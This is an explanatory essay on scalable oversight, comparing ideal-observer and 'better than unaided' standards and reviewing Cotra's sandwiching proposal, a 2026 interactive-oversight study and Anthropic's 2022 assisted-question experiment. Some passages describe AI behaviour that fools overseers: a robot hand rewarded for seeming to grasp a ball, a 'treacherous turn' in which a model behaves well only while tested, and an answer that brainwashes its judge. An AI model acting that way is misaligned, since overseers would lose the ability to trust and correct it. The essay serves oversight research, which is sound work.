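# Judging AI oversight by whether it improves on unaided human judgement

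## What an overseer is measured against

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task in hand. People label, score or write critiques of a model's answers, and developers use those verdicts to train the model, evaluate it and monitor it in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then fit a second model to predict the ratings and adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. If the raters make systematic mistakes, the training carries those mistakes into the model.

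In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Researchers have used two standards to judge how good such supervision must be. Some compare an overseer's verdict with that of a perfectly informed and careful judge. Others compare it with what the same people would have concluded on their own, which is a much lower bar but one that can actually be measured.

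### When the worker knows more than the supervisor

A homeowner who has her kitchen rewired can check that the lights come on, but she cannot see the cable behind the plaster. Even if the electrician left the wall open, she would not know whether the cable was thick enough for the oven. If someone explained that, she might still struggle to say how much extra she would pay for a larger safety margin.

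*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the same three obstacles for a person who rates an AI system. The rater may see only part of what the system did. The rater may lack the competence to assess what they do see, such as an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. And because people do not have full access to their own values, a rater who completely understands the system's behaviour may still be unable to give it a numerical score.

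Suppose homeowners pay bonuses for good work and judge it by what they can see. Electricians who spend their effort on switches and paint will earn more than those who spend it on cable. Training on human ratings creates the same pressure, because raters reward what they believe has happened. Lang and Forré recall an early case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

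The homeowner's obvious remedy is to bring in a second electrician, and most proposals for scalable oversight are versions of that idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes a hypothetical AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few suspect lines, and a person could quickly decide whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract.

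This makes the human's question smaller, which is a gain. But it also leaves the homeowner with two electricians who disagree, and she knows nothing about wiring that would help her choose between them. Judging whether the second opinion has improved her verdict requires a standard.

### The ideal observer

Under the ideal-observer standard, an overseer's verdict is adequate if it matches what a fully informed, carefully reasoning judge would conclude. The idea has a long history in ethics. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* summarises the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 proposal that a moral statement about an act means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way under certain conditions. A reference entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, lists the traits Firth gave this observer, who knows every non-moral fact, perceives everything, has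 no personal stake or passions in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The restriction to non-moral facts keeps the definition from being circular, because an observer who already knew which acts were right could not be used to explain what rightness is. Firth acknowledged that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought an idealised judge into the design of AI systems. In his "approval-directed" scheme, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer named Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length (a few hours, in one version), and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) replaces long thought with delegation. Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates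 how Hugh would answer with the help of that same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

The role of the ideal verdict changed between Firth and Christiano. In Firth's theory, the observer's reaction makes an act right. But many of the questions an AI overseer judges have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a cable will overheat, and there the ideal verdict is only very good evidence of the answer. When the question is what people want, as with a plan for a new city, the overseer's case is closer to Firth's. The difference matters for testing because there may be no answer key for a question of value, even though there can be one for a factual question.

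Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight is "amplified oversight", and its 2025 definition is the ideal-observer standard in modern dress. The aim, Shah and colleagues write, is for a human to give feedback on a single input to a superhuman AI, together with the AI's output, and for that feedback to be as good as could be achieved if the human met two conditions:

1. the human "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output"; and
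2. the human "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

The two conditions come from an argument about what would make an AI system safe. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. A system could not be misaligned if people knew everything it knew when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. Amplified oversight has the narrower aim of meeting these conditions for one output at a time. Shah and colleagues favour debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge.

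That link to a guarantee is the main attraction of the ideal standard. An overseer who met the standard on every output that mattered would have caught every knowing harm, while one who is merely better than last year's might be missing almost all of them.

### Doubts about the perfect judge

Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer is so far from human sensibilities that it is unclear how anyone could learn its reactions or why those reactions should bind anyone. He proposes a more modest judge based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and impartial bystander whom people learn to imagine by judging one another and being judged. He also has to answer a charge that theories of this kind often face, that the choice of idealisation is ad hoc. That choice can affect the verdict, since Smith's bystander and Firth's near-deity may disagree.

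Christiano saw the same difficulty in his own scheme. A person who thought for a very long time might become less interested in the real world or convinced that he was living in a simulation, so Christiano thought a few hours of reflection looked safer. Google DeepMind's second condition goes to the other extreme and assumes unlimited reflection. Hugh might judge the same output differently after ten thousand years than after an afternoon, and the definition uses the later verdict with no stated reason to think he would be wiser by then.

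The endless chain of Hughs has a similar problem. In a comment on the post by paulfchristiano, the user cousin_it pointed out that the definition refers to itself. A machine satisfies it if its answers match what Hugh would say after consulting that machine, and many different machines might pass. One of them could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer back. That machine would imitate him perfectly and so fit the definition as well as a wise machine does.

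Google DeepMind's first condition is also strange. Shah and colleagues accept that an AI may act on reasons nobody can put into words, such as statistical patterns in a large body of data or concepts with no short description in ordinary language. A human who understood all of those would have a mind unlike any real person's, and it is hard to see why their verdict would count as human.

This does very little damage in the case of the cable in the wall. Smith's bystander, Hugh after an afternoon and Firth's observer would all say that it will overheat, provided each had the relevant facts. When every reasonable idealisation leads to the same verdict, nobody needs to choose among them. The problem arises with contested values and with plans whose effects last for decades, which are among the things people might most want a very capable AI to help with.

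The other complaint is that nobody can observe the ideal judge at work. Kawall (2006) collects objections of this kind in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. One comes from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who attributes the worry to David Hume. It holds that people cannot take up an ideal observer's position or even begin to anticipate her reactions, so however earnestly they tried, they would have no common standard. Kawall answers that people can predict her reactions without taking up her position, just as someone with a good method can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. He argues that well-informed people of decent character can make these predictions reliably in most ordinary cases, and that this is enough for knowledge even if they are not certain that they are reliable.

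This is a respectable defence of moral knowledge, but it does not help much with AI oversight, for two reasons. Kawall relies on humans being able to get the relevant information in a broad range of cases, and scalable oversight is about the cases where they cannot. He also denies that knowing something requires knowing that you know it. A philosopher can drop that requirement, but someone deciding whether to release a model based on an oversight method needs grounds for thinking the method reliable. Those grounds would normally be a track record on questions with known answers, and anyone can compare one overseer's record with another's.

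### Better than unaided

Under the rival, comparative standard, an oversight method is adequate if its verdicts are reliably better than a stated baseline. The baseline here is unaided human judgement, meaning the same kind of judge answering the same kind of question without AI help. Much of the field already reports its results this way, whatever definitions it uses. For instance, Shah and colleagues' review of the evidence on AI-written critiques cites an experiment in which raters with critiques caught more bugs in code than raters without them. The benchmark was the performance of the unaided raters, not the judgement of someone with unlimited ability to reflect.

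Spelled out, the argument for the comparative standard needs four premises.

1. People can rank two overseers without describing a perfect one.
2. Ground truth on a test set supplies the ranking.
3. The ranking carries over from the test set to the questions that matter.
4. Doing better than the baseline is good enough for the intended use.

Premise 1 has a precedent in political philosophy. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argued that we can judge one available arrangement more just than another without a picture of the perfectly just society, much as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. A. John Simmons accepted the point about comparing heights in a 2010 essay, but replied that travellers who want to reach the highest peak need to know where it is, since the nearest upward path may lead away from it. Gerald Gaus developed this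 objection in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), arguing that on rugged ground a climber who only ever steps upward can end on a low summit from which every route to a higher one first goes down, though he also doubted that anyone sees the distant peaks clearly. Applied to oversight, the objection doesn't undermine any single comparison between tools, but it casts doubt on relying on a long series of them. A developer who always adopts whichever tool most raises raters' accuracy this quarter might settle on one that teaches them to agree with the model, and pass over a tool that would have slowed them down at first but eventually made them more accurate.

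Premise 2 depends on ground truth, the answers against which researchers score the verdicts. These answers can come from experts, from a formal check such as a computer-verified proof, or from later events. Bowman and colleagues use experts, in a design called sandwiching, where the model is more capable than the novices who supervise it and less capable than the experts. The novices may take no help from the experts, who assess the novices' performance at the end of each round. This design still needs somebody who knows better than the overseers under test, so a critic might say that it brings back the ideal judge under another name. But unlike Firth's observer, the experts are real people with limited time, whose verdicts are on record and can be disputed by other experts.

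Most of the risk is in premise 3. Bowman and colleagues describe the purpose of such experiments as finding techniques that will work on the first attempt, with no experts to correct the result, on systems that outperform the best experts. The test set therefore cannot include the questions that matter most. Shah and colleagues offer some support for the premise with their assumption of "approximate continuity", on which AI capabilities do not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. Developers could then test a method on each generation of models and catch a failing assumption before the gap between humans and AI grew too wide. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have to imitate this gap without knowing what it will look like for superhuman AI. Some hide information from the judge, but this leaves the judge's reasoning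 intact, and a future AI might also reason and persuade better. Others use a weak language model as the judge, which may reason too poorly to follow the arguments.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because "better" sounds like an endorsement. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip is right half the time. If unaided people score 55 per cent and assisted people 65, the method is an improvement, but more than a third of the verdicts are still wrong. That improvement might help a homeowner deciding which of two electricians to call back, but an authority that issues safety certificates could not use the method. So the premise needs a stated use, along with some idea of how much harm a wrong verdict would do there and what people would do without the method.

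### Four accuracies and three measures

The comparison comes down to four numbers, each a proportion of correct verdicts on the same set of questions. H is the accuracy of the human judge without help. M is the accuracy of the model alone. T, for team, is the accuracy of the judge with the model's assistance, and E is the accuracy of experts. Researchers can combine them into at least three measures of success:

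- the gain over the unaided judge, T − H;
- the gain over the better part, T − max(H, M), which compares the assisted judge with whichever of the human and the model does better alone;
- the share of the expert gap closed, (T − H) / (E − H).

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose three firms sell AI assistants that use photographs and meter readings to help homeowners tell whether wiring is safe. Each firm tests its product on a different kind of job. Electricians later strip out the wiring and test it to establish the ground truth. Licensed inspectors judge the same photographs and readings to give E.

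| Assistant | H | M | T | E | T − H | T − max(H, M) | (T − H) / (E − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50% | 80% | 74% | 90% | +24 points | −6 points | 60% |
| Lofts | 70% | 68% | 80% | 95% | +10 points | +10 points | 40% |
| Sockets | 84% | 75% | 88% | 89% | +4 points | +4 points | 80% |

Each firm can truthfully advertise the best result on one of the measures. The kitchen assistant has by far the largest gain over the unaided judge. But its users would have done better by always following its advice, because it was right 80 per cent of the time alone and they were right only 74 per cent with its help. They must have overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

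If they had simply deferred to the model, accepting its answers without an independent reason to think them right, T would have equalled M, and the gain over the unaided judge, T − H, would have risen to 30 points. Deference earns a positive T − H whenever the model is more accurate than the unaided judge, so a high score cannot show that anyone supervised the model. T − max(H, M) is at most zero under pure deference, so a positive value means that the human and the model together were more accurate than either was alone.

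One passage in Google DeepMind's document comes close to this stricter measure. Shah and colleagues write that if developers design the assistance well, the human and the AI together should outperform either alone. They also warn of over-reliance. A rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there.

Which of the two gains to use depends on what people would do otherwise. If they would judge alone, T − H is the improvement they get. If they would act on the model's answer directly, they need T − max(H, M) to see whether the human adds any accuracy. But M is the model's accuracy on the test set, and a judge who lost a few points there by second-guessing the model might catch its failures on different kinds of questions. This is premise 3 again, and the test results can't settle it.

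The share of the expert gap closed is the nearest of the three to the ideal-observer standard, with real experts in place of the perfect judge, but it is also the most fragile. The socket assistant scores 80 per cent because only five points separate homeowners from inspectors. If the inspectors had scored 90 instead of 89, the share would drop to 67 per cent. When the experts' own answers serve as the ground truth, E is 100 per cent by construction, and the same four-point gain closes only a quarter of the gap. If the experts do only as well as the unaided judge, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

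## Cotra's 2021 proposal: novices, a model and experts

Sandwiching, the design that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, started as a suggestion in Ajeya Cotra's blog post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity, urged AI safety researchers to practise supervision on existing models that outperform some people. She wanted novices to supervise a model as well as experts would. A commenter on her post suggested the easier test of whether novices improve on their own unaided judgement.

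### Health advice from GPT-3

Cotra's example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so she suspected that it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained only to continue text, so it might answer a question about a rash with whatever a random internet user would write. Cotra compares this to "a strange improv game". She calls a model narrowly superhuman if it could outperform a particular group of people at a particular task, so GPT-3 could qualify even if doctors still gave better advice.

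Suppose a developer pays laypeople to rate a model's health advice. The raters can reward clear, plausible answers, but they cannot tell whether a plausible answer is the best the model could have given. If the advice is mediocre, the model may not be capable of better, or training may have failed to bring out its full ability. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had got it.

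She called tasks of this kind "fuzzy", meaning that no simple program or fixed rule can supply an adequate training signal. Go is not fuzzy, because a computer can work out who won. That was enough to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, even though it probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Nobody can write a comparable rule for judging health advice or storytelling, so developers rely on human examples and ratings, which help only as far as people can produce or recognise good work.

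The closest precedent Cotra could find was a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. But the paid raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one, so the model hadn't really surpassed their judgement.

### Building the sandwich

Cotra's version of the sandwich has four steps.

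1. Experts train the model with demonstrations and feedback. The result sets the target.
2. Researchers devise a process that novices can carry out, with whatever help they like as long as it doesn't draw on the experts.
3. The novices use that process to train the model for the same task.
4. Researchers compare the novices' model with the experts' model.

She gave three examples. In the first, software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and people who cannot code then try to match the result. In the second, specialists in economics or physics train a model to give long answers to questions in their field, and people who know very little about it try to do the same. In the third, bilingual people set the target for translation between English and French, and the novices are fluent in one of the languages and have, at worst, only a dictionary for the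 other.

In the translation case, a novice who reads only English can tell whether an English sentence is fluent, but not whether it is faithful to the French. She might check the model's French by asking it to translate the French back into English and comparing the result with the original. That would catch some errors, but a model that confused two words in both directions would pass. Cotra expected the solution to combine several kinds of help, including models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, ways of dividing a problem among many people, and better training for the raters.

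It makes little commercial sense for a developer to have experts available and not use them, as Cotra acknowledged. The restriction lets the developer practise supervising models that outperform all humans.

### Keeping expert knowledge out

The ban on expert help also covers the novices' tools. The experts may set the target and mark the results, but nothing they produce may help to train the novices' model. Cotra mentioned this condition only in an appendix. When a commenter said this requirement makes the problem interesting, she agreed and said she should have emphasised it more.

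Suppose software engineers labelled thousands of bugs to build an assistant that flags bugs for the non-coders. If the non-coders then do well, the experiment has shown only that engineers' knowledge can reach a model indirectly. Once a model writes code that no engineer understands, nobody can label the bugs, so the method no longer works. Another commenter worried that sandwiching would be too easy, since a developer could simply train GPT-3 on a collection of expert medical advice, but the rule forbids this.

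Leaks can also happen through selection. If a team builds thirty assistants, has experts mark the results of each and keeps the best one, the experts' marks have determined which tool it uses, even if no expert helped to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who commented on a draft of the post, thought that people who are hard to fool could check a method developed with people who are easy to fool, as long as the researchers didn't try too many times. One remedy is to hold back a set of questions that the experts mark only once, at the end.

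Cotra hoped that tools that passed under this rule in several domains would keep working after models became better than the experts. She also sketched some alternatives to expert marking for that stage.

### Matching experts or beating novices

In a hypothetical run of the coding experiment with 100 test puzzles, non-coders without help train a model that solves 40. With an assistant they train one that solves 60, and software engineers train one that solves 85. The assistant passes the comparative test because it adds 20 puzzles to the non-coders' score. It fails Cotra's test because that score is still 25 puzzles below the engineers'. It closes 44 per cent of the gap between unaided novices and experts.

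These scores are for trained models, whereas H, T and E are the accuracies of people's verdicts. The two should usually rise together, but not always, because training on many ratings can average out the raters' random mistakes but not the mistakes they share.

Even Cotra's target is far below the ideal observer, since software engineers miss bugs. She compares two groups of real people, so her test is the comparative standard with a much more demanding baseline.

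Before introducing the experts, Cotra gave a looser general recipe. It asked for a procedure by which people could train a model to do a task better than they could do it themselves, and ideally better than they could recognise or verify unaided. A commenter who thought some researchers might be unable to attempt the full design proposed the explicit with-and-without test as a simpler way for them to measure progress. It checks whether people supervise better with the tool than without it, judged by how much they accomplish on the task. The commenter also suggested making novices out of competent people by giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts.

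The weaker test is much easier to run because it needs only an answer key, not a second model trained by specialists. But its proposer saw it as a way to measure progress and did not claim that passing it makes supervision good enough. The commenter also doubted that either shortcut covered the whole problem, since people will eventually want help with tasks for which they lack the right concepts, or which they could not understand even after years of study.

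### Conditions for a useful experiment

A follow-up post in August 2021 listed four things that a sandwiching project needs:

- a trustworthy measure of success, based on experts or another source of ground truth;
- a model that can do the task better than the novices who supervise it;
- headroom, meaning that ordinary methods such as training on the novices' own ratings fall well short, and do so mainly because the ratings are wrong and not because the model is incapable;
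- a natural plan of attack, as simple as possible, that the researchers expect to work.

Cotra's test needs headroom, meaning that unaided novices can't already train a model as well as experts can. Without that gap, novices with a useless tool will also match the experts, and the tool will wrongly appear to have helped. Her test is stricter than the comparative one only when the gap exists. The follow-up post gives preference to tasks on which even a more capable model would do no better under ordinary training, because the shortfall must then come from the supervision.

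The post scored one possible project against its own list. A model answers questions about a long document, and each rater sees only snippets of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). People who have read the whole document check the answers. The project got 5 out of 5 for its measure of success and 4 for its plan. It got 3 for the model, whose advantage over the raters came from an artificial restriction. Hiding text from the raters made the answers easy to check, but it also made the experiment less like the problem it was supposed to imitate. The project got 2 for headroom, because existing models might do nearly as well without any new technique.

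### Objections and replies

One commenter thought that Cotra's programme would most likely fail as the robot hand did, by producing work that looks good to its judges without being good. If the raters alone decided whether the project had succeeded, they would miss this, and the answers would also impress investors and engineers. The commenter thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the post because it addressed this problem, but still saw an 80 per cent chance that nobody could solve it across domains without major conceptual progress. Cotra accepted the danger but replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem, that nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard, and that attempts to solve it might produce the missing concepts.

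The sceptic thought there was already plenty of evidence that sandwiching was hard. A business owner knows roughly what she wants from a contract but knows no law, while her lawyer knows the law but not exactly what she wants. To succeed at sandwiching, the two of them would have to produce a contract as good as one from an owner who is also an expert in contract law. The sceptic argued that people have been in this position for centuries, and the expert owner usually still gets a much better contract. One reply was that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well. That is impractical in ordinary life, but an AI system might achieve something similar by dividing the work among a vast number of simulated copies of her, as in Christiano's chain of Hughs. Others saw no reason why many short consultations should be as good as a legal education.

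The comparison with lawyers is a good argument against expecting novices to match experts, but it supports the comparative standard. People hire lawyers because they expect a better contract than they would have written alone. They have some basis for expecting this, since lawyers sit exams and acquire reputations, and courts eventually test what they write. There is much less evidence of this kind for a new model.

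Another commenter raised a different problem, about values. If the crowd workers mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it, a method that turns the workers' feedback into the experts' answers would overrule the workers, and it is hard to see how that counts as helping them supervise. Sandwiching needs questions that the experts answer better because they know more. Health advice mostly meets this condition, but many questions about how society should use AI do not.

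Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Evan Hubinger doubted the whole approach of judging a model by its outputs. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to find where GPT-3's medical knowledge sits inside the model and get the model to use it, instead of applying outside pressure to a system whose workings nobody understands. Cotra described his attitude as "cautious relative optimism", and he agreed. He also wanted anyone who reported a success to list the conditions that had held during the experiment but might not hold later. For instance, the model might have been too weak to predict human psychology in detail, or the test questions might have closely resembled the training questions.

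Hubinger would have preferred direct work on getting models to answer truthfully. He feared that building a good health adviser would take a great deal of medical engineering unrelated to supervision. Cotra answered that a call for honesty would lead researchers to correct errors that people can already spot. She added that she wanted useful models only as a sign that the task had been hard enough. Hubinger then viewed the idea more favourably, although he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

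Cotra's post discussed the worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained, then causes harm once it knows training is over. She admitted that her projects were not designed to expose this and that she was very uncertain how much they would help. But she argued that no equally practical line of research tackled the problem directly, that milder forms of treachery would probably appear first and could be studied, and that much of the risk from AI came from more mundane failures. These are fair reasons to do the research, but the test could still miss a treacherous turn, because experts can mark only the answers a model gives during the test. A model that recognised the test could match the experts' standard on every question and still cause harm later.

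### A 2026 study of interactive oversight

Few researchers took up the proposal at first, and about twenty months later a reviewer of the post found little sandwiching work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) return to Cotra's strict definition, under which a method succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

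Their task is to plan a website. A user has a detailed site in mind but types only a sentence, such as a wish to build a recipe-sharing platform, and a model must write the requirements document that tells developers what to build. In the new method, a model divides the plan into a tree of small topics and asks the user to choose or rank options under each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model revises the remaining topics after each round, then writes the document. To get an answer key, Zhou and colleagues had language models write a full requirements document for each of a set of real websites and treated it as what the user wanted. The score is the share of requirements in the answer key that the new document satisfies.

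They ran 37 cases with each of three models and compared the method with free-form dialogue and with a commercial coding tool that asked the user no questions.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no dialogue | Free-form dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

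The 54 per cent improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free-form dialogue to 0.554. But free-form dialogue with Gemini did worse than no dialogue at all. Compared with the tool that asked no questions, the rise is 19 per cent for Gemini and less than 4 per cent for Claude. The 54 per cent figure also depends on how one combines the scores for the five parts of each document. A plain average of Gemini's five scores rises from 0.40 to 0.53, or 31 per cent.

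In all 37 cases, the language model DeepSeek-R1 simulated the non-expert user. Its instructions included the intended document, and another language model marked the results. When human annotators supplied the user's next answer in 272 unfinished dialogues, they agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68 per cent of the time. Only one real non-expert took part, working through 10 cases with GPT-5, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

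Zhou and colleagues did not test a human expert in the user's place, which is a serious gap because they define success by comparison with expert supervision. They treat a perfect match with the intended document as roughly the best that expert supervision could achieve, and they describe their non-experts' documents as "expert-level". Yet the best average in the table leaves a third of the requirements unmet. The method is nearly as good as expert supervision if a professional web developer answering the same questions would have scored 0.70, but far worse if she would have scored 0.95.

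A training experiment in the same paper comes closer to Cotra's comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask the questions. In one version, its only reward came from the simulated user, and it lost points whenever that user answered "don't care". In the other, it also earned a reward from an automated judge that had the intended document and stood in for the expert. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score was 0.616 before this training, 0.629 after training on the user's signal alone and 0.659 after training on both. The non-expert user's signal alone therefore produced about 30 per cent of the gain from both signals. With Gemini writing the documents, as it had during training, the scores were closer together, at 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56.

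## Anthropic's 2022 experiment with chat assistance

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the first test of Cotra's design, using a simplified version. They hired people to answer hard multiple-choice questions, with and without a chat assistant that often got such questions wrong. People with the assistant did better than both people without it and the assistant alone. This was the first experimental support for the comparative standard, although the assisted participants still fell well short of published estimates for experts.

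### The assistant, the questions and the participants

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic had trained it on human feedback to be helpful in conversation. Participants could type anything to it and could press a reset button, which wiped the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it on their screens. Resetting helped because the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake often shaped its later replies.

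Half the participants worked on MMLU, a collection of nearly 16,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. The other half worked on QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading questions about long stories and articles. Reading one of the stories properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, with help from an assistant that had the full text.

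Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task and paid them by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. As Bowman and colleagues point out, that order favours the unaided score if people learn as they go, though boredom would have the opposite effect. For each task, they dropped the person with by far the highest unaided score, which left four people in the analysis.

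| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people (H) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best result (M) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant (T) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert estimate (E) | 90% | 93.5% |
| Gain over the unaided judge, T − H | +18.2 points | +28.2 points |
| Gain over the better part, T − max(H, M) | +9.8 points | +9.9 points |
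| Share of the expert gap closed | 55% | 63% |

To get the assistant's best result, Bowman and colleagues had it write out its reasoning 20 times, used a second model trained to predict human ratings to pick one version, and asked for an answer based on that version. On MMLU they also showed it five sample questions with the correct answers, and it scored 65.6 per cent. With a plain prompt it scored 57.2 per cent, the same as the unaided novices who were supposed to supervise it. If they had used the lower score as M, the gain over the better of the model and the unaided person would have been 18.2 points instead of 9.8. The higher score is the right one to use, since anyone who can get 65.6 per cent automatically has no reason to settle for 57.2.

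The samples were small. With 100 questions, a score of about 75 per cent has a standard error of up to four points from the choice of questions alone. People with assistance almost certainly did better than unaided people, but their ten-point lead over the model is less certain.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. On MMLU, voting raised the unaided score from 57.2 to 66.0 per cent, so asking four people instead of one gave about half the benefit of the assistant. Voting raised the assisted score to 78.0 per cent, 12 points above the unaided vote. On QuALITY, voting barely helped unaided participants, who reached 50.0 per cent, but with the assistant they reached 86.0. That 36-point difference between the two votes is the largest improvement Bowman and colleagues report.

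### Where the expert figures come from

The expert score on the MMLU test is an estimate, because no group of experts took it. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how well people at the 95th percentile had done on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87 per cent on the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such scores, they made "an educated guess". Their estimate was 89.8 per cent, which Bowman and colleagues rounded to 90. The assisted participants would have closed 65 per cent of the gap between unaided and expert scores if the true expert score were 85 per cent, and 48 per cent of it if the true score were 95.

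The unaided baseline also depends heavily on who takes the test, so a gain over it means little without a description of the participants. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5 per cent on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues seem to have overlooked this result, since they write that they know of no other scores from human annotators. Their own participants, working without help, scored almost 23 points higher than those crowd workers, which is more than the assistant added.

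The QuALITY figure of 93.5 per cent comes from testing ordinary readers with more time. Pang and colleagues had three crowd workers read each passage without a time limit and took the majority answer to each of 367 questions. They scored those answers against a key set by the majority vote of other crowd workers, after discarding questions that produced no clear majority or that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable. The figure is therefore the rate at which one group of careful readers agreed with another on questions chosen for being clear.

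That figure comes from a vote, so it is fairer to compare it with the participants' votes. By that measure, the assistant closed 83 per cent of the gap on QuALITY instead of 63 per cent. But anyone could have closed that gap by spending half an hour with the story, so the result is weaker evidence about supervising a model that knows things its overseers could not easily find out.

### How participants questioned the assistant

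The assistant saw an exam question only if the participant typed it in, so participants could decide what to ask and in what order. On MMLU, the conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. On QuALITY, which was timed, they averaged 6.3 turns and almost no resets.

One MMLU question concerned a farmer who sells land under a deed that restricts later plots to single-family houses on at least two acres. The participant had to say whether the restriction was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a negative covenant or a covenant for quiet enjoyment. The participant asked the assistant what each kind of covenant was, then which would describe a limit on plot size. After a reset, the participant gave the assistant the whole question. Both times the assistant correctly answered that it was a negative covenant. The definitions gave the participant a reason to believe this, since a negative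 covenant is a promise not to do something.

Participants came to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for facts and definitions first, and one explained that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers". Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to look for inconsistencies. The assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant had spotted a real error but did harm when the participant was confused.

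On QuALITY, people asked the assistant for quotations and then searched the story for them. Even a paraphrase usually contained an unusual term they could search for, such as "radium gun". This gave them evidence that did not depend on the assistant. The method worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, where the assistant tended to invent things.

MMLU participants had no text to search and could not use the web. Bowman and colleagues reproduce a case in which this mattered, where the question was which leadership style made groups most productive in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others. The participant asked separately whether the answer was laissez-faire or authoritarian leadership. The assistant said no to both, and added in one reply that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. The participant chose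 democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. The participant could have noticed that the assistant ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle in one conversation and last in another, but both replies ruled out the right answer.

### Confidence and accuracy

On MMLU, the participants' average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent with the assistant, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, where they had badly underestimated their accuracy, confidence rose from 38 to 75 per cent and accuracy from 49 to 77 per cent, which left the two about equal.

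Results were similar on a finer measure, for which Bowman and colleagues calculated the gap between confidence and accuracy at each of five confidence levels and averaged the gaps. With the assistant, the average gap rose from 6 to 12 points on MMLU and fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY. One plausible reason is that QuALITY participants could check the assistant's claims against the story, whereas on MMLU a fluent explanation could raise participants' confidence without giving them a way to test it.

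The weighted vote of assisted participants was overconfident when it put the maximum of 99 per cent on an option. Those answers were right 81 per cent of the time on MMLU (84 questions) and 88 per cent on QuALITY (89 questions). About 16 and 11 of them were therefore wrong, whereas good calibration would have produced about one error on each task. They accounted for most of the vote's mistakes, which totalled 22 on MMLU and 14 on QuALITY. A developer who asked experts to check only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors.

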